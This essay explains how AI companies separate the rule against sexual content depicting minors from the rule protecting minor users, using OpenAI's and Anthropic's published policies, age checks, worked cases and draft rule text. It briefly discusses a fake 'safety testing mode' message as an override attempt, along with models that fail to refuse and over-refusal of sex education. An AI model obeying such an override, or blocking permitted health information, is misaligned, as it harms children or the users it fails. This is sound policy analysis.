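# Minor users and depicted minors: the two child-protection rules in AI sexual content policy

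## The two rules and why they are separate

Companies that run AI chatbots and image generators apply two rules about minors and sexual content. The *depicted-minor rule* bans sexual content in which a person or character is under 18, whatever the user's age. The *minor-user rule* bans sexual content, and sexual or romantic roleplay, with a user who is under 18, whatever the characters' ages. A policy that merges the two rules either permits too much or blocks too much. It may allow all sexual content once users prove they are adults, including sexual content about children, or it may block everything related to sex whenever there is any doubt about a user's age, which denies adults ordinary romance fiction and teenagers sex education.

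OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both keep the two rules separate in their published policies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how its models should behave and gives each rule a level of authority. In the October version, the depicted-minor rule sits at root level, where no message from anyone can override it. The general rule against erotica sits one level down, at system level, where OpenAI's own system message can change it but developers and users cannot. OpenAI gives the user's age as an example of a reason for such a change. In December, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Anthropic divides its rules by audience. The universal standards in its *Usage Policy* apply to all users and include a ban on child sexual abuse material, while products that serve minors are subject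 to additional guidelines.

### Four cases

Cross the user's age with the character's age and four cases result. The table covers requests for sexual content.

| User | Character | Which rule applies | Could proof of the user's age change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Adult | Neither; the product's own policy on erotica decides | Yes, if the product has an adult-content mode, a setting that permits sexual content to users accepted as adults |
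| Adult | Minor | Depicted-minor rule | No |
| Minor | Adult | Minor-user rule | Yes; if the user turns out to be an adult, only the product's policy on erotica remains |
| Minor | Minor | Both | No; proof of adulthood would lift the minor-user rule and leave the depicted-minor rule in place |

If a character is a minor, the user's age doesn't affect whether to refuse. A system can therefore check the characters' ages first and consider the user's age only if every character is an adult.

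The table does not cover romance without sex, and the rules apply to it differently. A chaste story about two fifteen-year-olds who fall in love breaks neither rule, but a chatbot that plays the boyfriend of a fifteen-year-old user breaks the minor-user rule even if nothing sexual happens.

### What each rule is for

The most obvious reason for the depicted-minor rule is the abuse of real children. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual imagery of children, though laws differ on whether wholly generated images and text count. A photograph of abuse records a crime against a particular child, and each new use of it wrongs that child again. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company filters such material out of its training data, reports attempts to upload it and blocks attempts to make its models produce sexual content involving minors. Image generators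 also let someone harm a real child without abusing them in person, by turning an ordinary picture of the child into a sexual one. The child then has to live with an image that classmates or strangers may believe is real.

Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse the child, can happen through text alone. Anthropic's API policy, as quoted by the policy archive ConductAtlas, bans help with grooming, including content that impersonates a minor. The rule therefore applies even to a product with no image feature. According to Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025), Claude models produced text but no images or videos in May 2025, and the company's ban on furthering sexual harm to children still applied to them.

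The claim that sexual fiction about invented children encourages abuse is much less settled. Its proponents argue that such material makes sexual interest in children feel normal and lowers a would-be abuser's inhibitions. Critics answer that no real child is involved. They add that people who seek the material probably had the interest beforehand, so a link between reading and offending would be weak evidence that one causes the other, and that the material may replace offending for some people.

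A policy writer does not have to settle that dispute about cause and effect, because two practical reasons for covering fiction hold either way. A model cannot reliably distinguish an invented child from a real one under a changed name. A user can also add a fictional frame in one sentence, so an exemption for fiction would make the rule largely ineffective. Both OpenAI and Anthropic include fiction in their bans. This restricts serious novelists and people who want to write about their own abuse, though OpenAI eases the restriction somewhat by allowing non-graphic educational discussion and non-graphic personal accounts.

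The minor-user rule instead protects the user. A love scene between two thirty-year-olds may be harmless for most readers but inappropriate for a fourteen-year-old. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites known differences between teenagers and adults in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation.

A chatbot playing a lover raises a concern beyond exposure to sexual material, because it responds and adapts to the teenager, who becomes a participant. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which offers ready-made teen policies to other developers, separates the two problems, with one policy for graphic sexual content and another for romantic or violent roleplay. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described "emotional overreliance" on the technology as common among young people.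 In the same article, Allison Mishkin, the company's head of child development, said OpenAI had reviewed which cues from a model might lead a teenager to form a relationship with it. The restrictions in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) accordingly go further than a block on roleplay. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

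It is harder to say how much harm a romantic chatbot does to a typical teenager. OpenAI's January announcement on age prediction refers to the literature on child development but names no study. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the teen principles, but its statement, which OpenAI published, recommends precautions and human contact in general terms and does not mention romance. The ban on romantic roleplay is best read as a precaution, and it seems defensible, since a teenager who cannot flirt with a chatbot loses fairly little.

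The rules also differ in whether the user may be a danger to children or is a child who needs protection. Under the depicted-minor rule, OpenAI's policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, commits the company to report apparent CSAM and child endangerment to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Under the minor-user rule, OpenAI wants teenagers in riskier conversations to be offered safer alternatives and encouraged to seek help offline. A moderation team that uses one procedure for both rules will eventually treat a teenager who needs help as a suspect.

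### Readable age and hidden age

A character's age often appears in the request or the output. The Model Spec includes a sample request for a sexual story about a high-school freshman and a teacher, and the word "freshman" shows that the character is a minor. Nothing about the user could change that, so OpenAI can write the rule with no exception for any class of user.

A model can still misapply an absolutely worded rule, because some requests give no age and some images show a figure who could be 16 or 22. But the evidence is in the conversation, so a human reviewer can use it afterwards to check the model's judgment.

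A fifteen-year-old and a forty-year-old can type the same sentence, so someone other than the model has to supply the user's age. On ChatGPT, OpenAI estimates age from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. The problem is harder for companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI concedes in the Model Spec that the model there has no way of knowing whether an end user exists apart from the developer.

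Anthropic leaves much of that job to the company that runs the product. Its *Child safety guidance for developers* requires developers whose products admit minors to consult a separate set of guidelines. Anthropic suggests age verification, content filtering and monitoring there, because it considers these organisations best placed to understand how their users behave.

The minor-user rule therefore depends on an estimate of age, which can be wrong in two ways. A *missed minor* is a user under 18 whom the system treats as an adult, and a *flagged adult* is an adult whom it treats as under 18. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, and it prefers flagging adults to missing minors. When it is unsure of a user's age or lacks information, it applies the *under-18 experience*, the version of the product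 with stricter content rules. This default is tolerable only because an adult can restore full access with a selfie. The depicted-minor rule has no equivalent remedy, because it applies regardless of the user's age.

*Age assurance* covers every method of establishing a user's age or age band. The weakest is age declaration, in which the user states an age or date of birth without any check. In age prediction, a model estimates from account data and behaviour whether the user is under 18. Facial age estimation uses a selfie to estimate age without identifying the person. Age verification confirms the user's age from an identity document or another authoritative record. A single product can use several of these methods. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the age on the account, a verified age or a prediction may determine whether an account is eligible for the teen version.

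### Where the rules meet

In first-person roleplay, the user speaks as "I" and the chatbot answers in character. If the user is sixteen, the scene includes a sixteen-year-old, so any sexual content in it depicts a minor and both rules apply, even if the chatbot's character is an adult. Anthropic's policy fits this reading because its ban on sexualising minors expressly includes roleplay with the model.

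A company might let parents or developers relax some protections for teenagers, but because the two rules overlap, the ban on sexual roleplay with a teenage user cannot be one of them. The depicted-minor rule would still prohibit it even if the minor-user rule were relaxed. Only the minor-user rule covers romantic roleplay with no sexual content, so a company has to decide deliberately that no parent or developer may turn that protection off.

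First-person roleplay also weakens the contrast between a character's age, which can be read in the text, and a user's age, which is hidden. The "I" of the scene has the user's age, which the system may have wrong. If the system mistakes a minor for an adult and gives them an erotic story about adults, they have received content meant for someone older. In a sexual roleplay, the minor also becomes a character, so the system breaks its absolute rule against sexual depictions of minors without any sign of this in the text. A company that offers sexual roleplay to adults therefore has reason to require stronger proof of age for it than for written erotica, although both fall under the same adult-content mode.

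A teenager may claim to be playing a thirty-year-old woman. The minor-user rule still bars the exchange, so nobody has to decide whether the invented age counts.

### Six requests

1. A verified adult asks for a sexual story about a schoolchild. The depicted-minor rule applies and the model refuses. The user's proof of age is genuine and irrelevant. In the sample answer in the Model Spec, the assistant declines and offers a related story without sexual detail, about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences.

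2. A 15-year-old asks how contraception works. Neither rule stands in the way, because factual health information is not sexual content in the sense of either. OpenAI's depicted-minor rule leaves room for non-graphic sex education, and the Model Spec includes a plain question about intercourse to which the correct response is a biological explanation and a refusal counts as an error. A filter that reacts to the vocabulary would fail exactly the user whom the minor-user rule exists to protect.

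3. A 16-year-old asks a chatbot to act as a romantic partner. The minor-user rule applies, although the request contains nothing sexual. Under the August 2026 restrictions, ChatGPT should decline the part and also keep romantic language out of the rest of the conversation. The refusal can be kind, and it should not treat the teenager as an offender. If the user pushes the scene towards sex, the depicted-minor rule applies as well.

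4. An adult wants help with a memoir chapter about abuse that she suffered at eleven. This comes close to the depicted-minor rule, and the exemption for non-graphic personal accounts covers it. The model can help in a factual tone and must leave out graphic description. Her age makes no difference here. A survivor of fifteen who wanted to write down what had happened would need the same latitude, and would also need encouragement to seek help from someone she trusts.

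5. A user whose age the system cannot estimate with confidence asks for an explicit scene between a married couple in their forties. The characters raise no problem, so everything turns on the user. OpenAI's default puts this person in the under-18 experience, and the answer is no until better evidence of age arrives. Even then the product's policy on erotica has the last word. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, an adult who asked for a steamy story would have received a version with the explicit detail left out.

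6. Partway through a sexual roleplay, a verified adult announces that his character is 17. The depicted-minor rule applies from that message on, and the model has to end the sexual content, however the scene began. Had he announced that he himself was 17, both rules would apply, and the system would hold a verified record that contradicts the user's own words. The safer course is to stop and check the age again. If the record was right, the cost is an interruption for one adult, while the opposite mistake would continue a sexual exchange with a minor.

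## Writing the rule against sexualising minors

OpenAI's depicted-minor rule takes up two short paragraphs of the Model Spec. It is a good starting point for anyone drafting such a rule, because OpenAI has published it in several editions with sample answers. The two paragraphs also leave some questions open.

### Prohibited, restricted and sensitive content

OpenAI sorts content its models should not generate into three classes. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is allowed in suitable contexts. Restricted content, such as detailed weapons instructions, is allowed only when the user supplies the text and asks the model to translate, summarise or reformat it. Prohibited content is not allowed even then, and this class contains only sexual content involving minors. OpenAI says it keeps the class so small to give users as much freedom as possible.

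| Content | Class | Level of authority | May the model rework text that the user supplies? | Contexts that make it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Prohibited | Root | No | None, though non-graphic education and personal accounts of harm fall outside the ban |
| Detailed weapons instructions | Restricted | Root | Yes, without adding to it | None |
| Erotica | Sensitive | System | Yes, without adding to it | Scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar |

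Weapons instructions sit in a milder class than a sexual story about a child because the classes depend on which exceptions apply. OpenAI argues for an exception that lets the model translate or reformat weapons instructions the user supplies, since the user already has the text, other tools could do the same work, and content moderators need this kind of help. The argument is weaker for sexual text about children. Translating or polishing such a text produces new sexual material, for new readers or in better prose, and the model cannot tell whether an investigator is studying the document or the user wrote it an hour ago.

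The class determines whether a good purpose can justify an output, and the level of authority determines who can change the rule. If a company copied only the root label and kept a general exception for reworking users' texts, nobody could switch off the ban, but the model would still translate sexual stories about children on request.

It is unclear how the rule applies to moderation work. The ban on transformations probably doesn't cover classification, because a moderator who asks whether a text breaks the rule needs only a label, which contains no sexual content. The ban would prohibit translating graphic evidence for a court. A company with customers in either field should tell the model explicitly which tasks the rule allows.

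### What the wording covers and leaves open

OpenAI forbids the model to "introduce, elaborate on, endorse, justify, or offer alternative ways to access" sexual material about minors, real or invented. "Introduce" covers adding a minor to a scene that the user began with adults, and "elaborate on" covers continuing a text that the user started. "Endorse" and "justify" extend the ban from stories to arguments, such as an essay defending sexual contact with children. The final phrase rules out a refusal that tells the user where else to look. OpenAI also treats disguised output, such as text in cipher or another language, the same as plain output.

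The depicted-minor rule doesn't define sexual content, so it is unclear whether a novel may mention in half a sentence that two seventeen-year-olds slept together. It also doesn't specify any medium, unlike the erotica rule, which lists text, audio and images. The depicted-minor rule presumably covers all three, but a drafter can make this explicit with a few words.

A worse gap concerns characters with no stated age. OpenAI generally wants the model to assume best intentions when an ambiguous request has a reasonable reading that is acceptable. Under that principle, a model asked for a sexual story about "a student" would assume a twenty-year-old at university and write it. A wrong assumption of this kind does little harm on most topics, but here it produces the one kind of content that OpenAI bans in every circumstance.

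This rule should have the opposite default. If the context leaves a character's age in doubt, the model should leave out sexual content until it is clear that the character is an adult. A statement that the character is 18 shouldn't be enough if the rest of the description is of a child.

### From a bare refusal to an explained one

The April and October 2025 editions both include the sample request about a high-school freshman and a teacher, but with different model answers. In April, OpenAI (2025) gave a one-sentence refusal with no reason as the correct response. By October, it had replaced this with the refusal described earlier, which gives a reason and offers a non-sexual story. This fits a wider change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company replaced its old refusal style in September 2025 with what it calls safe completion, which is meant to make answers near a safety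 boundary more helpful and transparent.

An explained refusal is better for a novelist, who learns what help is still available, and for a user whose adult character the model has mistaken for a teenager. But offering other help also keeps the conversation going with someone who may only want the prohibited version and will try to steer the substitute back towards it.

OpenAI recognises elsewhere that offering an alternative is sometimes wrong. Beside a sample request about producing more of a dangerous biological agent, it notes that a hard refusal is appropriate when the user has malicious intent. The same distinction would work for the depicted-minor rule. A storyteller whose purpose is unclear would be offered the alternative. A user who asks for sexual content about a real child, or who states a sexual interest in children, would get no substitute story, though the model could still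 mention a helpline for people worried about their own sexual thoughts.

### Why the erotica rule sits one level lower

The Model Spec sets out a procedure for resolving conflicting instructions. The model collects every instruction that might apply and gives each one the authority of its source, which from highest to lowest is root, system, developer, user or guideline. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with a higher one, has been replaced by a later one at the same level, or looks like a mistake.

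Suppose OpenAI sends a system message permitting erotica on an account it accepts as an adult's. The message replaces the general ban on erotica, because the ban is also a system-level rule and the message comes later. The same permission from a developer does not override the ban, because developers rank below the system level. A user's statement that he is an adult does not override it either, because users also rank below that level.

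Now suppose a system message announces a "safety testing mode" with no content limits. If OpenAI really sent it, the message could lift the ban on erotica but could not affect anything at root level, so the model would still refuse the request for a story about the freshman.

This is how an adult-content mode can exist without changing the depicted-minor rule. In a comment on the erotica rule, OpenAI mentions that it has been exploring a "grown-up mode", which many users and developers requested after the first Model Spec appeared in May 2024.

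The separation is fairly recent. In the April 2025 edition, OpenAI put both rules at the same "platform" level, which had the same authority as system messages. The depicted-minor rule was already worded as absolute, but it ranked no higher than the ban on erotica. According to the release notes, OpenAI renamed the platform level "root" in September 2025 and moved it above the system level.

Since then, OpenAI has been unable to relax the depicted-minor rule without editing a public document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this constraint as one purpose of publishing rules, since any change must then be explicit. The same article groups root-level and system-level rules as hard rules because neither users nor developers can override them. The two bans therefore look equally fixed to a developer, but they differ in what OpenAI may do by itself.

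The ranking protects the text of the rule better than it protects the results of applying it. When explicit content is off for everyone, a model that mistakes a sixteen-year-old character for an adult will usually write a love story without explicit scenes. In an adult-content mode, the same mistake produces sexual content about a minor. A company that opens such a mode leaves its depicted-minor rule unchanged but removes a safety margin that made errors in applying the rule less serious.

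### Changes since October 2025

Neither of the two later updates in OpenAI's log, up to 18 August 2026, names a change to the depicted-minor rule or the erotica rule. The December 2025 update added principles for users under 18, and OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* says that the existing principles still apply to both adults and teenagers. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. Both log entries also mention small edits without listing them, so anyone quoting the rules should use the current edition.

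### What a second policy adds

Anthropic's ban is broader than the Model Spec's rule on conduct towards real children because it explicitly includes grooming. A rule about only sexual content would miss non-sexual messages meant to win a child's trust.

OpenAI's text is more useful on exceptions because it explicitly permits the model to discuss abuse and sex education without graphic detail. A ban alone leaves that permission implicit, so a cautious model will probably refuse some discussions that should be allowed. A company writing its rule from scratch would do well to take its list of banned conduct from Anthropic and its exceptions from OpenAI.

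### Enforcing the rule

Enforcement begins with the training data, before a model exists. OpenAI filters abuse material out of its training data. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from Runway, which makes AI video generators, describes a combination of hash matching, child-safety classifiers and moderation by a language model. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so it is reliable for material that investigators have already catalogued but cannot detect new material. Classifiers can assess unfamiliar material, but they make more mistakes.

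Runway also keeps sexual content involving adults out of its training data. This is a sensible precaution because an image model that has learned what children look like from ordinary pictures, and what sex looks like from pictures of adults, may be able to combine the two even if it has never seen an abusive image. Excluding this content also makes the model bad at generating adult sexual content. A company that wants an adult-content mode for images therefore gives up much of this protection and has to rely on the later stages.

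The next step is to train the model to refuse. OpenAI wants the rule to hold "under any circumstances", but no training method yet guarantees that it will. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of current behaviour, and admits that its production models don't fully match it. Training can lag behind a new edition or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. It also cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn a different lesson from the one its developers intended.

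When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it, and the dropped parts could include the message that gave a character's age. A product that offers long roleplay should therefore store characters' ages separately, where every later check can use them.

Models sometimes fail to refuse prohibited requests, so companies such as OpenAI also run classifiers on inputs and outputs. An input classifier can stop a request before the model generates anything, which matters because the output itself may be illegal. An output classifier catches prohibited content that came from an innocent-looking request or the model's own mistake. Both will also block some sex education and some survivors' accounts, especially if they react to vocabulary, so the company needs to test them on a sample of permitted conversations.

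After the checks, OpenAI can act against accounts that break its usage policies, in addition to making the reports mentioned earlier to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

Refusing a request, closing an account and filing a report need different thresholds. A novelist who asks for a scene that the rule forbids should get a refusal but keep her account. If someone uploads an abuse image, the company should close the account and file a report. If every refusal automatically led to a report, many reports would be about ambiguous fiction, and investigators would have less time for cases where a child is in danger.

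The number of reports a company files is a poor measure of its product's safety. A company that searches harder will report more, and a rising total can result from better detection, more users or more abuse.

### The Grok images

In early 2026, researchers reported that people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of minors. Checking users' ages would not have prevented this, because an adult who passes the check can make such an image as easily as a teenager can. The child who needs protection is the one in the picture, who may never have used the product. A strict age check might even have made xAI less careful about what verified adults could generate.

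The checks that could have helped examine the input and output images. Text filters can often use words like "freshman" to identify a minor, but image checks have to estimate the person's age from appearance, and they will sometimes mistake a sixteen-year-old for an adult.

Under a broader rule against sexualising photographs of any real person who hasn't consented, the model doesn't need to estimate the person's age. OpenAI intends to keep prohibiting sexual deepfakes even if it permits erotica. People usually defend that ban as a protection for adult women, but it also protects minors who look older than they are. A company that allows users to edit photographs should treat the ban as part of its child protection.

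### Serious fiction and survivors' writing

Critics object that such a broad ban also restricts people who write about abuse for good reasons. OpenAI's exceptions for non-graphic education and personal accounts partly address this objection, but they require the model to keep a factual tone.

The rule allows literary criticism. A student writing on Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita*, whose narrator abuses a twelve-year-old girl and excuses himself at length, can get help with the novel's structure and with how the excuses affect a reader, because explaining a character's self-justification is different from justifying the abuse. A model might still refuse because of the subject, which would be a mistake under OpenAI's wording.

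The rule serves novelists less well. OpenAI's alternative story about the freshman shows that fiction may deal with abuse and its consequences, and many good novels on the subject contain no explicit scene. But the exceptions cover education and personal accounts but not art, which the erotica rule includes. A writer who believes a scene has to be explicit to be honest will get no help with it. I don't expect a better-worded exception to fix this, because the model would have to judge a stranger's literary purpose from a few messages, and anyone can claim one.

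Survivors of child sexual abuse have the strongest complaint against this rule. A woman might write a chapter about being abused at eleven, with graphic passages, and want its grammar corrected. The exception for reworking users' own material covers other sensitive text but not prohibited content, so the model can't correct the graphic passages, even though she wrote them. It can still correct the rest of the chapter, discuss its order and pacing, or suggest how a passage might work with less detail.

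A human editor could work on the remaining pages, but some survivors would rather show them to a machine than to a person. A curt refusal can sound like a judgment that their story is obscene, so the model should explain that the limit concerns graphic detail and that it will keep helping.

Requiring a factual tone is harder to defend. A memoir may need the voice of a frightened or confused child, and that voice doesn't make the text sexual. OpenAI presumably wants to keep out any erotic tone, and a rule could prohibit that tone directly.

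### A draft of the rule

A drafter who kept OpenAI's structure and filled its gaps might arrive at something like this:

> The model must not produce sexual content in which a person or character is under 18. This applies in every medium, in fiction and roleplay, and to every user. The model also must not continue, translate or improve such material that the user supplies, argue in favour of it, or help anyone find it. If a character's age is in doubt, the model leaves out the sexual content. A stated adult age does not lift the ban if the rest of the description presents a child. The model must not help anyone groom a child, even if the text it would write contains nothing sexual. It may give factual sex education, and it may classify material for moderators. It may discuss abuse without graphic detail for education, prevention, reporting or criticism, and may help people write non-graphic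 accounts of their own abuse in any tone that is not erotic. Fiction may mention that a sexual event took place but may not depict it. No message from a user, a developer or the company can change this rule.

The sentence on fiction is the most likely to cause disagreement. It would let a novel for teenagers acknowledge that its characters have sex, as many published ones do, and some companies will object even to that. Those companies should forbid it explicitly, because without a clear rule a model will allow such an acknowledgement in some conversations and refuse it in others.

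## Writing the rule for users who are minors

The minor-user rule is harder to write than the depicted-minor rule because teenagers have good reasons to ask about most of the subjects it covers. A sixteen-year-old may ask about sex because she is thinking of having it or because she is studying for a biology exam. The drafter has to decide which topics to restrict, whether to include romance as well as sex, and whether to treat fiction differently. The drafter also has to specify what stays available, which is easy to forget because a model that refuses too much causes no visible problem.

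### The December 2025 principles

OpenAI added its Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec in December 2025. They rest on four commitments. The model should put teen safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals. It should promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and pointing to trusted resources. It should "treat teens like teens", which OpenAI explains as neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults. It should also be transparent by setting clear expectations.

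The commitments to safety and to treating teens like teens can conflict. Refusing to describe the symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection is condescending, but a cautious developer could defend it as safe, and OpenAI's wording puts safety first. The wording doesn't mention that refusing can also be dangerous. A teenager who gets no answer may go untreated or ask a stranger online. Anyone who borrows the safety commitment should add that it covers the risks of refusing.

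The restricted topics fall into two tiers. OpenAI wants the model to take extra care with romantic or sexual roleplay, graphic material, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and body image, drugs and dangerous stunts, and requests to keep risky behaviour secret. Its release notes give a shorter list of things the model should refuse to take part in, including sexualised or violent immersive roleplay and any effort to conceal harm. The model can still answer questions about topics that call for extra care. If a company put every sensitive topic in the refusal tier, its model couldn't answer those questions, and sex education would probably be among the first topics lost.

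The scheme is least strict on explicit content. OpenAI describes its teen safeguards as "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful or developmentally inappropriate content, which is weaker than a ban. This matters little while the general rule against erotica covers every user. Once a company opens an adult-content mode, the general rule no longer keeps erotica from minors, so the minor-user rule needs its own flat prohibition on sexual content.

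OpenAI wrote the principles for everyone from 13 to 17. The American Psychological Association's statement on them recommends a more protective approach for younger users, and thirteen-year-olds differ greatly from seventeen-year-olds in this area. But a product that only estimates whether someone is over or under 18 can't reliably tell the two apart. It would have to rely on the stated age, and a younger teenager can easily claim to be older. A single ban on roleplay for all users from 13 to 17 therefore makes sense. Explanations can still vary, since a user's question often shows roughly how much they already know.

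### Romance and fictional framing

OpenAI's rule for minors covers romance as well as sex. Under the December text, according to Fox News, models should avoid immersive romantic roleplay and first-person intimacy with teenagers, and should avoid sexual or violent roleplay even when it isn't graphic. The words "immersive" and "first-person" matter more than "romantic" because they limit the restriction on romance to conversations in which the chatbot speaks as someone in a relationship with the user. A teenager can still get help with an essay on *Jane Eyre* or a short story in which two classmates go to a dance.

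A rule that covered only sexual content would be easier to apply, because sexual content is easier to recognise than affection. But it would allow a chatbot to play a minor's devoted girlfriend every night for a year, as long as it wrote nothing sexual. The rule would not address the user's participation, which makes roleplay different from reading.

ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that the ban on first-person romantic or sexual roleplay applies even to fictional, historical or educational prompts. An exemption for fiction would permit everything the rule bans, because all roleplay is fiction.

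Strictly read, the rule blocks some innocent uses. Suppose a fifteen-year-old is playing Juliet in a school play and asks the chatbot to read Romeo's lines while she practises. The model would have to decline, though it could explain the verse and suggest how to deliver it. A drafter could reasonably allow the model to read a published script word for word, provided the script contains no sexual scene, but forbid it to improvise. Keeping to the script stops the exchange from drifting into a conversation between the chatbot and the girl herself.

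Requests to rehearse for real life are harder to judge. For example, a shy boy might want to practise asking a classmate out, with the chatbot playing the classmate. This could plausibly help him, but it is also a first-person romantic roleplay with a minor. The model can give him most of that help by writing a short sample conversation between two named characters or by commenting on what he plans to say. These options are less vivid than a rehearsal but seem better, because a model that plays the classmate has no clear point at which to stop.

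### Who can switch the principles on or off

In the December edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI explains that a conversation can carry a signal for the model to apply the Under-18 Principles. The authority of these rules depends partly on that signal, which comes from the system level, so a teenager can't cancel it by arguing, however well, that the principles don't apply to him.

*OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) describes the protections for minors as part of the baseline experience rather than options that users can turn off. O'Leary is OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, so this is a statement of what the company intends.

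Relying on a signal simplifies the model's job but creates a single point of failure. If the signal is missing, the model treats a minor as an adult and doesn't apply the teen rules on romance. Root-level rules still give that minor some protection because they apply in every conversation. In one of them, a section from October 2025 called "Respect real-world ties", OpenAI discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant.

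A user may tell the model his age. OpenAI automatically places people in ChatGPT for Teens, its current under-18 experience, if its system estimates that they are under 18 or if they state an age between 13 and 17. A company without such a system should tell the model to apply the minor-user rule as soon as a user says he is fifteen. Otherwise the model could reply sympathetically about being fifteen and then carry on flirting because no system has flagged him as a minor.

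The principles are written for ChatGPT. A developer who builds a homework app or a game on OpenAI's models has to decide separately which users are minors and which rules apply to them.

### From forbidden scenes to forbidden language

The August 2026 revision extended the rule beyond roleplay to romantic language, encouragement of emotional dependence, and suggestions that the AI has feelings or consciousness. O'Leary adds claims that the AI is human.

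The December rule applied to particular scenes, while the August rule applies to the chatbot's manner in every conversation. For example, an algebra tutor might end each session by telling a teenager how much it looked forward to seeing her. Even without roleplay or a request for romance, the tutor has implied a feeling and given her a reason to come back other than learning algebra.

Some of these phrases are ordinary politeness, which makes the rule awkward to apply. Taken literally, "I'm so sorry that happened to you" implies a feeling. A model that avoided every such phrase would sound cold at the worst moments, such as when a girl has just told it that a coach touched her. But a model can be warm without making claims about its inner life. "That should not have happened, and it was not your fault" comforts her at least as well and is true no matter who writes it. A company should include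 examples like this in its training material, because a bare ban on implied feelings will make models sound stiff.

Emotional dependence also needs a definition. A teenager who uses the chatbot every day for French homework depends on it in a sense, but that shouldn't concern anyone. Dependence becomes a problem when the model presents itself as a replacement for people or makes the teenager feel guilty for leaving, and drafters can explicitly forbid both.

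The settings available to teenagers are in tension with the new rule. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* reports that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style for the chatbot and turn up its warmth and enthusiasm. The organisation, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested this on a teen account linked to a parent's account. OpenAI answers that personalisation should feel personal "without blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship".

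The conflict is real but smaller than it looks, because OpenAI states in the Model Spec that customisation in its own products should never override a principle above guideline level, the lowest of its five levels. A warmth setting is therefore allowed to change the tone but not to bring back endearments or declarations of feeling. A model trained to sound warmer might still break that rule, and a company can find out only by testing the teen rules with the warmth setting at its maximum. If the model implies affection in those tests, the easiest fix is to remove the setting for teenagers, who would lose very little.

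### What parents can change

OpenAI lets parents with linked accounts set quiet hours and study hours, manage selected settings (including sensitive content and data controls), and receive safety notifications in limited high-risk situations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that parents link accounts with the teenager's permission, so some teenagers will have no linked parent, and the default settings have to be good enough without one.

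It is less clear how far a parent can loosen the rules. When OpenAI first announced parental controls, it planned to let parents adjust the rules for age-appropriate behaviour, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. It is reasonable to let a parent allow a graphic account of a battle for a history project, but not roleplay. A company does not have to accept a parent's judgment that his daughter is mature enough for a chatbot to act as her boyfriend, and an abusive parent might give permission for his own purposes.

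Notifications raise the opposite concern, that a parent may learn too much. In August, OpenAI added alerts related to eating disorders, and says that it limits what it shares and focuses on moments when offline support may matter. A fourteen-year-old who wonders whether he is gay isn't in an emergency, but an alert could create one if his parents react badly. A policy should therefore explicitly exclude questions about sexual orientation from alerts, and not leave that decision to a classifier that has learned to associate sexual words with risk.

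Memory, too, can both help and harm minors. O'Leary argues that features that carry context between conversations help ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and recognise concerning patterns. This is plausible for romance, since dependence builds up over weeks and a single conversation may show no sign of it. But a memory feature that records signs of loneliness may also store a question about a pregnancy test, which relatives could see on a shared family computer. A teen product should let the user delete such an entry and should avoid bringing it up unprompted.

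ChatGPT for Teens also includes reminders that caution teenagers against uploading private or sensitive images. OpenAI illustrates the feature with a photograph of maths notes, but it could matter far more for a teenager about to upload a naked picture of herself. The reminder comes before the upload, and once she uploads the picture, the company holds a sexual image of a minor and the procedures for the depicted-minor rule apply, even if her reasons were innocent.

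### OpenAI's policies for other developers

In March 2026, OpenAI released six teen safety policies for developers. Each is a prompt, a written definition that the developer gives to a classifier along with the content to check. The classifier reasons about the content using the policy and returns a decision. OpenAI wrote the policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight safety model, which anyone can download and run, but they also work with other reasoning models.

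A conventional classifier learns a category from thousands of labelled examples and needs new training when the category changes. If a classifier follows a written policy instead, the developer can change the category by editing the text. If it keeps flagging lessons about puberty, someone can add a sentence that excludes them and try again the same afternoon, though a careless edit takes effect just as quickly.

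A classifier can usually recognise graphic sexual content in a single message, but romantic or violent roleplay depends on how the two parties to a conversation relate to each other. "Sleep well, I'll be here tomorrow" might be a reminder from a study app or a line from a pretend boyfriend, and only the earlier messages show which. The developer should therefore give the roleplay classifier a stretch of the conversation rather than one reply at a time.

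The pairing of romance with violence looks odd until one notices that the policy sorts by form. A chatbot that plays a lover and one that plays a torturer both draw the teenager into a scene. If a developer applies each policy according to its title, common cases divide like this:

| What the chatbot produces for a teenager | Graphic sexual content policy | Romantic or violent roleplay policy |
|---|---|---|
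| An explicit story about two adults, in the third person | Applies | Does not apply |
| Affectionate messages as the user's boyfriend, with nothing sexual | Does not apply | Applies |
| An explicit scene with the user as one of the lovers | Applies | Applies |
| A factual explanation of how pregnancy begins | Does not apply | Does not apply |
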